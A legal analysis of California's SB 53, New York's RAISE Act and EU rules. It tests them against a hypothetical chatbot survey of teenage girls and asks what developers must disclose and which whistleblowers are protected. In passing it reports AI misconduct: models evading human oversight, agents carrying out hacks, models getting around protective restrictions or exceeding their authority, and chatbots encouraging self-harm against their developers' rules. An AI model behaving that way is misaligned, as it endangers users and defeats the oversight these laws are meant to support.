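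The July analysis used this idea to justify the list of dangerous conduct. A search engine might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model could guide them through making a new one. A large cyberattack once required a skilled computer scientist, but a model could find the weaknesses and write the code by itself.

By this standard, worse body image was never likely to count. Teenagers had compared themselves with fashion models in magazines for decades before Instagram. The leaked research itself helped make the harm look familiar.

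That arguably does not settle the matter for chatbots, because a chatbot that a girl confides in, and that answers her at any hour, is very different from a feed of photographs. The July analysis notes that people are forming intimate bonds with chatbots designed to keep them engaged through flattery, and that social media companies are investing in "AI friends". But it notes this in a passage about the risk that a few powerful actors could sway large numbers of people with propaganda, and the passage does not discuss the effect on users' own health.

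According to the same analysis, the severity threshold was set high so that the bill would capture "only the most dire situations". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis, *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a September hearing, lists changes that narrowed the bill further in response to opponents' concerns. The bill no longer required independent audits, and the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. The revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million. Some kinds of critical safety incident now counted only if they had resulted in harm.

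The definition of catastrophic risk also changed between July and September. The July draft required the risk to involve more than 100 people, but the harm could arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The September version lowered the number to 50 and kept only the single incident. A company that kept offering its chatbot to teenagers after learning that it made some of them ill might well be engaged in a course of conduct, so the July wording could perhaps have allowed the 2,600 serious injuries in the worked example to be added together. The chatbot case would still have failed, because the July draft also required a "dangerous capability" from a list much like the final one.

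There are good reasons for a narrow law. It is easier to tell whether a model has helped someone attack a power grid than whether it has made a teenager unhappy, and an agency that received reports of every kind of harm might overlook the ones about weapons. Legislators can also address other harms separately, as California did in 2025 with a law on companion chatbots. Still, according to the July analysis, bias, deepfakes and privacy violations had already affected people, while loss of control and large-scale malicious use were less well established. SB 53 concentrates on the less established group, where the potential harm is greatest.

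### New York's earlier test of "critical harm"

New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, before Governor Hochul negotiated changes that brought it into line with California's law. The June version covered *critical harm* instead of catastrophic risk. An earlier print of the bill from the New York State Senate defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused or materially enabled by a developer's model. The harm had to result either from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting with limited human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

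This test was wider than the present one in two respects. It did not expressly require a single incident, so one could argue for adding up separate deaths. It also covered any crime in New York's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, as well as aiding and abetting such a crime. One such crime is intentionally helping someone attempt suicide. If a hundred people had killed themselves with the same model's encouragement, a prosecutor could have argued that this was critical harm, but would have had difficulty proving the equivalent of criminal intent in the model.

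The survey would not have met this test either. It is not a crime for a chatbot to make girls feel worse about their bodies, and few of the girls have a serious injury. The version awaiting the governor's signature was also stricter about causes. As the Future of Privacy Forum explains, the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and those activities had to be a "substantial factor" in it. A survey that asks girls what they think the cause is, without a comparison group, could not show either.

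The earlier print's incident rules would not have changed the result. They covered the critical failure of a developer's technical controls, which could include a filter failing to stop a conversation about suicide. But the failure had to provide "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

### Tobacco research and the findings in SB 53

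The experts' report also drew on the history of the tobacco industry, which has much more in common with Instagram than biological weapons do. In a passage that both committee analyses quote, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that this history shows the need to "promote transparency around companies’ internal risk assessments and research findings". The committee's staff recalled that tobacco companies had concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer, and presented SB 53's transparency reports as a way to keep AI companies from doing the same.

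The tobacco companies had found that their product harmed its users. Customers smoked cigarettes as intended and fell ill separately, years later. Smoking kills hundreds of thousands of Americans a year, far above any threshold of 50, but those deaths do not arise from a single incident, and smoking is nothing like the conduct on SB 53's list. If a 1950s cigarette law had defined catastrophic risk the same way, the companies could have kept their research secret.

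The comparison may have been only about secrecy, since the passage goes on to discuss what developers know about their models' "capabilities and risks". The experts did not necessarily want AI companies to publish everything they learn about their users. But the comparison is an odd justification for SB 53, because a law with SB 53's definition would not have solved the problem in the example.

The same mismatch appears throughout the statute. Besides finding (f), on companies' internal research into their technologies' impacts, SB 53 includes a finding that describes incident reports as a useful way to monitor the "post-deployment impacts" of AI and another about alerting the public to "serious risks and harms". In ordinary English, a chatbot's effect on how teenage girls see their bodies is an impact, and a company's survey of those girls is internal research on it.

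The duties that follow are worded more narrowly. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, and must summarise its assessments of those risks in its transparency reports. The ban on misleading statements covers what a developer says about catastrophic risk and, for a large developer, about its compliance with its own framework. None of these provisions mentions research on impacts.

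The findings cannot fill that gap, though a court might consult them to interpret an unclear term such as "loss of control". A developer must publish only a few things regardless of catastrophic risk, such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. These describe the product and don't include information about its users' well-being.

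## What developers must publish and report in California and New York

Each state's law gives developers four ways to share what they know about their models, two through their own websites and two through reports to a government office. In California, that office is the Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with wildfires and earthquakes. In New York, it is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new part of the Department of Financial Services.

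| Channel | Contents | Recipient | Timing | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | How a large developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk | Company website | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days | Yes, apart from redactions |
| Transparency report | Basic facts about a model; from large developers, also summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Company website | By the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes, apart from redactions |
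| Internal-use summary | Large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models | State office | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No |
| Incident report | Date, short description, why the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use | State office; for imminent danger, police or another suitable authority | California 15 days, New York 72 hours; imminent danger 24 hours | No, only anonymised totals |

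The survey in the chatbot case fits none of these channels, mainly because of the definition of catastrophic risk. Even if legislators expanded the definition to include teenagers' mental health, some channels would still not cover the survey, and another would send it to officials but not to parents.

### What goes on the website

The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the protections it then applies and its use of outside assessors. The two states' requirements are nearly identical (Morrison Foerster describes them as identical), but California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

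A framework sets out a method and contains no results. Even under a wider definition of harm, it would not include the survey, but it might describe how the company studies its teenage users and what result would lead it to change the product. That would still be useful, because outsiders could then ask whether the company had reached its own threshold.

A developer could also put such a passage in its framework voluntarily. If it promised to survey teenagers every year and publish the results, an attorney general could argue that the promise had become binding, because both laws penalise a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. The company would reply that the statutes define a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, so a promise about teenagers is not part of it even if it appears in the same document. Neither statute settles the point, so a cautious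 lawyer would put the promise in a separate document.

Every frontier developer's transparency report on a model must include basic facts such as the release date, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. A mother could use that contact to ask whether the company had studied its product's effect on teenagers, but the company would have no duty to answer. If the company had responded to the survey by barring users under 16, its next report would have to mention the restriction but not the reason for it.

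Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results in the report. The survey would belong there if mental health counted as a catastrophic risk, but the report is due when a model comes out, and a company can survey the model's users only after that. The company would not have to publish again until it released a new or substantially modified model, and it could then say that the survey concerned the old one. To cover findings like Instagram's, a law would have to require companies to update the report when they learn something important about a model already in use.

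Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. In 2021, Facebook called its research on teenagers proprietary, and a chatbot company might try to redact its survey as a trade secret. But it would have to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allowed, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

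### What goes to the state

The internal-use summaries cover what a company does with its own models, such as having them write code or run experiments. One risk legislators had in mind was a model evading human oversight. Teenagers who talk to a public chatbot are outside users, so the survey does not belong in these summaries, however broadly one defines harm.

California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule and notify the state, but in New York DIGIT has to agree to a different one. New York's current guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after each calendar quarter ends, according to National Law Review, so a summary for January to March 2027 would be due by 30 April.

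Incident reports are more promising because one type of critical safety incident, loss of control, requires only a single death or bodily injury. The survey contains no such event. But suppose a researcher interviews some respondents and learns that one went to hospital after the chatbot encouraged her to hurt herself. Suppose also that the company's lawyers accept the wider meaning of "loss of control", which includes a chatbot breaking its developer's safety rules.

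In New York, the company would have to report within 72 hours of having grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so it could not wait for an internal investigation to end. In California, it would have 15 days from discovering the incident. Its report would give the date, a short description of what happened and the reasons it qualified. Neither law expressly requires the company to attach the survey or to mention that a third of the girls with body-image problems had answered "worse".

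If the survey was anonymous, the company might never get that far, because it could not find out which girl had been in hospital or when, or read her conversations. Anonymity is good practice in research on teenagers, but it makes a reportable incident harder to find.

The 24-hour rule applies only when a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, so it would not necessarily cover the 16 teenagers whose suicidal thoughts began on the chatbot. A teenager who tells a chatbot that she plans to kill herself tonight is in imminent danger, but because no death or injury has occurred yet, there is no loss of control in the statutory sense. Unless another kind of critical safety incident has occurred, neither law requires the company to alert anyone.

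### Who can read the reports

Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act and its New York equivalent, which let anyone request government documents. So even if the survey or an injury behind it were reportable, the report would go to officials, and parents would have no right to see it. Neither state's AI transparency law requires the company or the state to tell the family of someone who was hurt.

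In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the legislature justifies the secrecy by saying that publication "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". This makes sense for a cyberattack, where a report might describe a weakness that the company has not yet repaired. It makes much less sense for a survey of teenagers, because knowing the share of girls who feel worse would not help anyone carry out an attack.

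A better argument for confidentiality is that companies may be more willing to report doubtful cases if the reports don't immediately become public. Facebook made a similar argument to the senators in 2021. By then it had discussed its findings frankly inside the company for almost two years without telling the public about them.

California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services may send these reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. In New York, DIGIT may send them to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange them securely over an existing platform for financial regulators. Sharing reports could help a health department notice that several companies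 had reported similar injuries, but families would learn of the pattern only if an official decided to warn them.

Members of the public can also submit incident reports, so the Habibs, whose son's death the previous section described, could file one about ChatGPT. The two offices must review reports from developers, but reviewing reports from the public is optional. Parents would also lack the most important evidence, because the company has its other users' conversations and they do not.

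### The ban on misleading statements

A company that keeps its research private may still talk about the subject in public. Both laws ban materially false or misleading statements only if they concern catastrophic risk, its management or, for large developers, compliance with the framework. The ban does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

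According to Wells and colleagues, Mark Zuckerberg was asked about children and mental health at a congressional hearing in March 2021. He said that in the research he had seen, using social apps to connect with other people could have positive mental-health benefits. Suppose the head of the chatbot company has read the survey and says the same about its chatbot.

The answer would be true, but it would leave out body image, the one problem on which more girls had answered "worse" than "better". Whether that omission is misleading is debatable, but neither AI law would apply, because the statement is about teenagers' well-being, not catastrophic risk or the framework. The laws also wouldn't apply if the company told an outright lie, such as that no teenager had ever said the chatbot made her feel worse.

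The answer changes if the company mentions its framework. It might say, "We assessed this model under our safety framework and found no serious risk to teenagers." If the assessment covered only weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, a listener would get the wrong idea of what the company had examined. An attorney general could argue that this was a misleading statement about how the company had implemented its framework. Saying that every word was accurate would be a weak defence, because the law covers misleading statements as well as false ones.

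In practice, the ban gives a company reason to be careful when it invokes its framework. It doesn't stop the company from playing down harm to teenagers without mentioning the framework, or from saying nothing. Other laws might still apply to a lie about such harm, since neither statute displaces general rules against deceiving consumers.

California's penalty for breaking any of these rules is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. New York's is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. In New York, DIGIT can separately fine a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its registration. The main penalties apply only to large frontier developers, which the law firm Davis Polk notes leaves a gap in New York's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. The gap doesn't affect the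 chatbot case because the developer is large.

These penalties are small for a company of Facebook's size. On average, it took in $1 million of revenue in less than ten minutes in 2018. Publicity and the risk of further lawsuits might deter it more. But raising the maximum penalty would not force it to disclose the survey, because keeping the survey private violates neither law.

### What companies disclose by choice

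Some AI companies already publish more about their users than the two laws require. The best-known example is OpenAI's October 2025 post *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations*. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

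OpenAI had recently put its weekly users at more than 800 million, so its estimates come to roughly 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal intent, 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million with signs of emotional reliance. The groups may overlap, so adding them could count some people more than once. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and that its estimates might change considerably as it learned more.

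No AI transparency law required OpenAI to publish these figures. SB 53 was not yet in force, and it would not require their disclosure today, because they describe people in distress rather than a single incident of a kind the law lists. Neither state's law requires OpenAI to update them.

OpenAI's figures also differ from Instagram's because they estimate how many people in distress use ChatGPT, not whether ChatGPT made them better or worse. Someone may have had suicidal thoughts for years before mentioning them to a chatbot, and may have received good advice from it. Instagram's researchers asked users, however imperfectly, about the app's effect on them. OpenAI published its estimates along with good news about its latest model, which behaved as the company wanted in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. That test measures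 what the model writes, and a company could publish the results while withholding a survey of its users.

System cards, the documents that companies publish with new models, combine required and voluntary material. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026, includes tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. If the model is above the computing threshold, SB 53 requires a summary of assessments like these. The card also describes how the model responded to test conversations about suicide and self-harm, including some weaknesses, though SB 53 does not require this.

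SB 53 allows a developer to publish its transparency report inside a system card, and it encourages disclosures that match or exceed the industry's best practices. New York's law copies the permission but omits the encouragement. A single document is convenient, but readers may assume that the same rules apply to all of it. Under SB 53, a developer could face a penalty for exaggerating its results on biological weapons, but not for exaggerating its results on suicide a few pages later. It could also drop the pages on suicide from its next card.

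Tests like these check for bad answers. But months of conversations with a chatbot about dieting might leave a girl feeling worse even if each reply was harmless by itself. Only research on actual users is likely to detect this kind of harm.

Much less is known about the confidential channels. California has published no official count of the incident reports it has received since January 2026, because the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first annual summary until 1 January 2027. The summary will contain anonymised totals, so it may not reveal which companies have filed. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates of stricter regulation want a lower reporting threshold that would cover more incidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

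### How California could change its rules

The Department of Technology's annual review of SB 53 concerns only whom the law covers. The department must consider, for example, whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it and whether outsiders can verify this. The review does not include the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. The department could presumably comment on them anyway, but only the legislature can act on its advice.

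The Office of Emergency Services cannot fill the gap by regulation either. SB 53 authorises it to make regulations only on whether developers may follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of California's. Davis Polk noted that no equivalent federal rules existed.

A quicker way to change the law opened in September 2026, when Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend amendments. He asked how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", such as the recent hacks by AI agents. The recommendations came out on 18 November. According to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they include wider incident reporting, independent testing, a state power to order a model's emergency shutdown, and possible limits on using AI to design its own successors.

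Anthropic and OpenAI had submitted their own proposals in October. Both supported the reporting of cases in which a model gets around protective restrictions or exceeds its authority, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026). The companies probably had hacking in mind, but a chatbot that encourages suicide despite rules against it has arguably got around a restriction too. Depending on the wording, such a change could therefore make individual conversations reportable before anyone was hurt.

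Anthropic also proposed that developers publish risk reports at least every six months. This would solve the timing problem with transparency reports, because a company would have to report on models already in use. It would compel disclosure of the survey only if the reports had to cover harm to users, and nothing in the public outline of California's recommendations suggests such a requirement. Newsom has addressed children's safety separately, signing 13 bills to protect children from technology eight days before his order on AI safety.

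### New York's power to require more

New York gave its office more discretion. DIGIT's annual report, due from 2028, may recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act, including the definitions of harm. Section 1429 also lets the office make rules to implement the act. DIGIT may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it decides that doing so would "facilitate safety and transparency consistent with the underlying purpose" of the act. The examples in the New York State Senate's text are information after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing, and sending frameworks to the office.

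DIGIT has a decent argument that it could use section 1429 to make the chatbot company hand over its survey. The section refers to "safety", while the rest of the act uses the narrower term "catastrophic risk". Its examples follow the words "including but not limited to", so DIGIT may go beyond them. The act's opening findings create no duties, but they mention companies' internal research and consumer protection, which helps to identify the "underlying purpose" that section 1429 refers to. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), describes the department's rulemaking authority as broad.

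A company challenging such a rule would point to the rest of the act. All the act's duties to assess risk concern catastrophes, and the three examples in section 1429 are closely related to existing duties, so a requirement to disclose surveys about body image would be a new kind of duty. The company might also argue that saying DIGIT "may consider" further requirements is oddly weak wording if the legislature meant to let it impose them, though the general power to make rules partly counters this argument.

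New York's courts have also stopped agencies from making policy that belongs to the legislature. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a public health council's restrictions on indoor smoking, partly because legislators had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on the issue. Section 1429 would help DIGIT because it expressly mentions new reporting requirements, but DIGIT belongs to a financial regulator and has less claim to expertise in health than the council did. New York has passed a separate law on chatbots and minors, which The Paypers reports will take effect in June 2027. A court could take that law as a sign that legislators wanted to deal with teenagers outside the RAISE Act.

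A general rule requiring developers to disclose every finding of harm to users would probably not survive such a challenge, but a narrower rule would have a better chance. Since section 1429 expressly mentions information after a critical safety incident, DIGIT could require a company that reports a death or injury to hand over any research it has on similar harm. If a teenager's suicide counted as a loss of control, the company would then have to give the state the survey along with its incident report. DIGIT would still have to decide whether to require publication, which section 1429 also mentions. This approach would work only if someone had already been hurt and "loss of control" had its wider meaning.

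Any such rule would take time because, as Davis Polk notes, the department must give notice of proposed rules and accept comments, so companies could object before a rule took effect. DIGIT is also very new, and got its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, in September 2026, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. National Law Review's guide of 30 November covers the registration portal and the guidance on quarterly summaries but mentions no proposed rule on additional disclosures.

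In November the state also opened a research centre at Binghamton University to test AI models independently. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. Its researchers could ask a chatbot thousands of questions about dieting and record the answers, but they would have to run their own survey to learn how teenagers feel after using it.

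## Whether an employee who leaked the research would be protected

Even if a company may legally keep a survey private, an employee can leak it, as happened with Instagram's. SB 53's opening findings call whistleblower protections "key instruments to increase transparency". So although the company in the chatbot case has no duty to publish its survey, the law might help the public learn of it by protecting whoever leaks it.

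### What Haugen disclosed and to whom

Frances Haugen joined Facebook in 2019. According to her written *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), she first led product management for the civic misinformation team and later worked on counter-espionage. Neither job involved teenagers' mental health. On 5 October 2021, a senator asked her whether she had raised the research with her supervisors. According to the official record, the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), she replied that she had not worked on the subject and that the research was "freely available to anyone in the company".

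She told the senators that she realised outside help was necessary when Facebook dissolved its Civic Integrity team after the 2020 election. CNN's *Facebook whistleblower testifies company ‘is operating in the shadows’* reports that she released tens of thousands of pages of internal research and documents. She filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices what companies tell investors, and leaked documents to *The Wall Street Journal*, according to EPIC's *Senate Committee Hears Testimony of Facebook Whistleblower* (2021). She also gave documents to Congress and testified to a Senate subcommittee in October and a House subcommittee in December.

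Facebook responded to the Senate hearing within minutes, saying that Haugen had worked there for less than two years, had no direct reports and had testified more than six times that she did not work on the subject in question (ABC News, 2021). Facebook was trying to discredit her, but whether she worked on the subject would also matter under SB 53, which protects people according to the job they do.

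Haugen had already left Facebook when the *Journal* published its articles, so the company could no longer fire her, but it could still have sued her over the documents. Senator Blumenthal promised at the hearing to do "anything and everything" to protect her from retaliation and legal action, though his promise did not give her a legal defence.

### SB 53's whistleblower chapter

SB 53 added a chapter to California's Labor Code that forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees for reporting certain information to certain recipients. It also forbids contracts and policies that prevent such reports. Suppose the researcher who ran the survey in the chatbot case takes it to the SEC, Congress and a newspaper, as Haugen did with Instagram's research.

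To be protected, the employee must first be a *covered employee*, which the statute defines as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Her job is to find out how teenagers feel after using the chatbot, and a finding that some percentage of girls feel worse is not a critical safety incident. She might qualify if she also worked on preventing the chatbot from encouraging self-harm and a court accepted the wider meaning of "loss of control". *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility for protection.

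Someone with a counter-espionage job like Haugen's might be a covered employee, even though the researcher who wrote the survey was not. At an AI company, that job could well include stopping foreign spies from stealing a model's weights, and a theft that leads to death, injury or property damage is a critical safety incident under this chapter. An employee who guarded the weights and came across the survey on the company's internal network could therefore be covered.

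Neither of them would meet the next requirement, that a covered employee have reasonable cause to believe the information shows one of two things. The first is that the company is creating a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that comes from a catastrophic risk. The survey might show a danger to public health, but a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident and conduct on the law's list of dangerous conduct. The second is that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules, but keeping the survey private violates none of them.

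Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* describes the protected information as anything related to critical safety incidents, which makes the chapter sound broader than it is. Under the statute, even an employee who reports that a user died after a loss of control needs to point to a catastrophic risk or a violation, such as the company's failure to report the death to the state.

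The last requirement is that the employee disclose the information to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has authority to look into the problem. The SEC is a federal authority, and Congress probably is too, though the statute doesn't define the term. A newspaper is not on the list, so the chapter would not protect the leak to the press through which parents learned about Instagram's research.

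An employee's report to the Attorney General would not reach parents either. In AGORA's copy of the statute, such reports are exempt from the Public Records Act, and the Attorney General's annual summaries, due from 1 January 2027, will contain only anonymised totals.

Employees who meet all the requirements get useful protection. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, update them monthly on the investigation and, in most cases, share their reports with officers and directors every quarter. This could help when a company's leaders don't know about a problem, but it would have done little at Facebook, where top executives had already reviewed the research.

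The chapter also makes retaliation easier to prove. The employee need only show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, for legitimate reasons. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an opinion piece in favour of stronger protection, describes a case where such a rule could matter. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53's rule on proof would apply only if her concerns had met the chapter's other requirements, and concerns about children's safety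 usually would not involve a catastrophic risk.

### California's general whistleblower law

An employee who falls outside the chapter can still rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which SB 53 expressly preserves. This older law protects employees in any job who report a problem to a government or law enforcement agency, a supervisor, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct it. The law also protects testimony at a hearing held by a public body, so it could cover testimony like Haugen's to the Senate.

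But the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a law or regulation. She can be mistaken, as long as her belief is reasonable. Evidence that the product hurts people is not enough. If the researcher tells the Attorney General that a third of the girls with body-image problems say the chatbot makes those problems worse, she has described a harm without identifying a law that the company has broken.

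In June 2024, before SB 53 existed, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. Sayidali and colleagues note that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help these employees because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage.

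Section 1102.5 would give the researcher more protection if the company lied about its research than if it said nothing. If the company announced that no teenager had ever said the chatbot made them feel worse, the survey would be evidence that it had deceived consumers, and section 1102.5 would protect her for taking the survey to the Attorney General. A false claim about what the company had tested under its safety framework could have the same effect, because the claim would itself violate SB 53.

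### Securities law

Haugen's complaints to the SEC relied on a different body of law. They concerned the company's honesty as well as its products. She told the Senate that Facebook had repeatedly misled the public about its research on children's safety, and her written statement said the company kept vital information from shareholders, among others.

Two federal statutes protect people who report suspected securities fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers employees of public companies who report to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 covers people who report to the SEC, and entitles them to 10–30% of the money collected if their information leads to penalties above $1 million. The SEC also prohibits using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to it.

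The researcher would again have difficulty finding a violation. There would be one only if the company had misled investors about something material, meaning something a reasonable investor would consider important. The company could argue that the survey was too small to change anyone's view of its shares. That argument would be weaker if several states were suing the company over harm to children, since the survey might then affect how much it had to pay.

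In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue over an omission under the main rule against misleading statements only if the omission makes something the company said misleading. The researcher would have a case to bring to the SEC if the chatbot company had told investors that its research showed teenagers were doing well, but probably not if it had never mentioned teenagers.

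Sarbanes-Oxley may not apply, because some large AI developers are private companies. Dodd-Frank is more useful in that case, since a private company can also commit fraud when it sells shares.

Neither statute is likely to cover a leak to the press. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court for the western states ruled against two Boeing auditors who had lost their jobs after talking to a Seattle newspaper about the company's internal controls. The court held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects only reports to the recipients it lists, and the media are not among them. The *Journal*'s right to print Haugen's documents did not give her a right to supply them.

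### New York

The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower chapter. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier drafts included whistleblower protections.

That matters less because New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's on the point most relevant to the survey. Since 2022, section 740 of New York's Labor Law has protected employees who report a violation of law or a practice they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The wording is very close to SB 53's but omits the reference to catastrophic risk, so a lawful product can qualify.

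A researcher in New York could therefore argue that the survey revealed such a danger. Her argument would be stronger if she relied on the 16 teenagers who said their suicidal thoughts began on the chatbot than if she relied on the girls who felt worse about their bodies. The company would reply that 16 people's own judgement of the cause does not establish a specific danger. But the law requires only a reasonable belief, a standard that tentative research can meet. She would usually have to make a good-faith effort to notify the company before going to a public body. Section 740 does not protect leaks to newspapers either.

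### The EU

The AI Act extends the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. This protection has applied since 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the AI Office opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches directly to it. People can report anonymously and in any official EU language, and the AI Office can ask them follow-up questions without learning who they are.

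The Directive covers former employees and contractors as well as current staff. It also defines a breach more broadly than section 1102.5, because it includes conduct that is formally legal but defeats the purpose of the rules. If the AI Act's duty to assess systemic risks extends to teenagers' mental health, a researcher could argue that leaving the survey out of the company's assessment defeats the duty's purpose. If the duty does not extend that far, she has little to report under the Act, even if the survey's findings are worrying.

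Unlike the American laws, the Directive expressly protects some disclosures to the public. An employee may go to the press if she has reported to the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action in time, normally within three months. She may go straight to the press if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach poses an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or that the authorities are unlikely to deal with it. Someone in Haugen's position could report to the AI Office first and approach a newspaper if it did not act in time.

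Whether the Directive protects an employee could depend on where she works. EU countries apply it through their own laws, and a researcher employed by an American company in San Francisco would probably struggle to use those laws to get her job back. A colleague in Dublin or Paris who leaked the same slides would be in a much stronger position.

### The proposed federal law

At Haugen's hearing in 2021, Senator John Thune promoted a bill to explore a federal programme for whistleblowers at large technology companies. Congress still has not passed a whistleblower law specifically for AI workers. The main proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with support from both parties on 15 May 2025.

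The bill would fill several of the gaps in SB 53. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whether or not they work on catastrophic risk. They could report security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law on AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger that AI may pose to public safety. Such a danger could come from a lawful product. The article gives chatbots that reinforce their users' delusions as an example of why the bill is necessary, though a legal commentary does not determine what the bill would cover.

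In the chatbot case, the researcher would say that executives read her slides and did nothing. The company might answer that feeling worse about one's body is not a danger to public safety, or that it was already planning to change the product, as Facebook said of Instagram. The bill would protect her from retaliation but offer no financial reward.

Its prospects are uncertain. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote in support to the chairman of the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, which has jurisdiction over the bill. But the bill tracker Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists only one of that committee's 23 members as a cosponsor. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Legal 500 reported that it was still pending on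 5 November. If Congress does not pass it before the new members take their seats in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

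## The EU duty to assess systemic risks

The EU's whistleblower rules would help the researcher in the chatbot case only if the AI Act's duty to assess systemic risks covers teenagers' mental health. If it does, the company may have to tell the European Commission about her survey even if nobody leaks it.

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission, they must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level", including risks from the use of their models. A teenager's conversation with a chatbot is such a use. But Article 55 does not require providers to publish their assessments or to send them to anyone without being asked. Providers make those commitments only by signing the Code of Practice.

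### The definition of systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk in Article 3(65). In the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the independent experts Samwald, Bengio and colleagues treat the definition as having three essential parts:

1. The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm, actual or reasonably foreseeable, to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
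3. It "can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

Unlike the state laws' definition, the EU's has no casualty threshold, single-incident requirement or list of dangerous conduct, so a regulator could add together the 2,600 serious injuries in the earlier worked example.

The survey most easily meets the condition about impact. If three million teenage girls in the EU used the chatbot, the percentages in that example would mean that 390,000 of them say it made their body image worse. The definition expressly counts harm to public health as a way of affecting the market, so trade does not have to suffer. As under the state laws, the harm need only be foreseeable, not proven.

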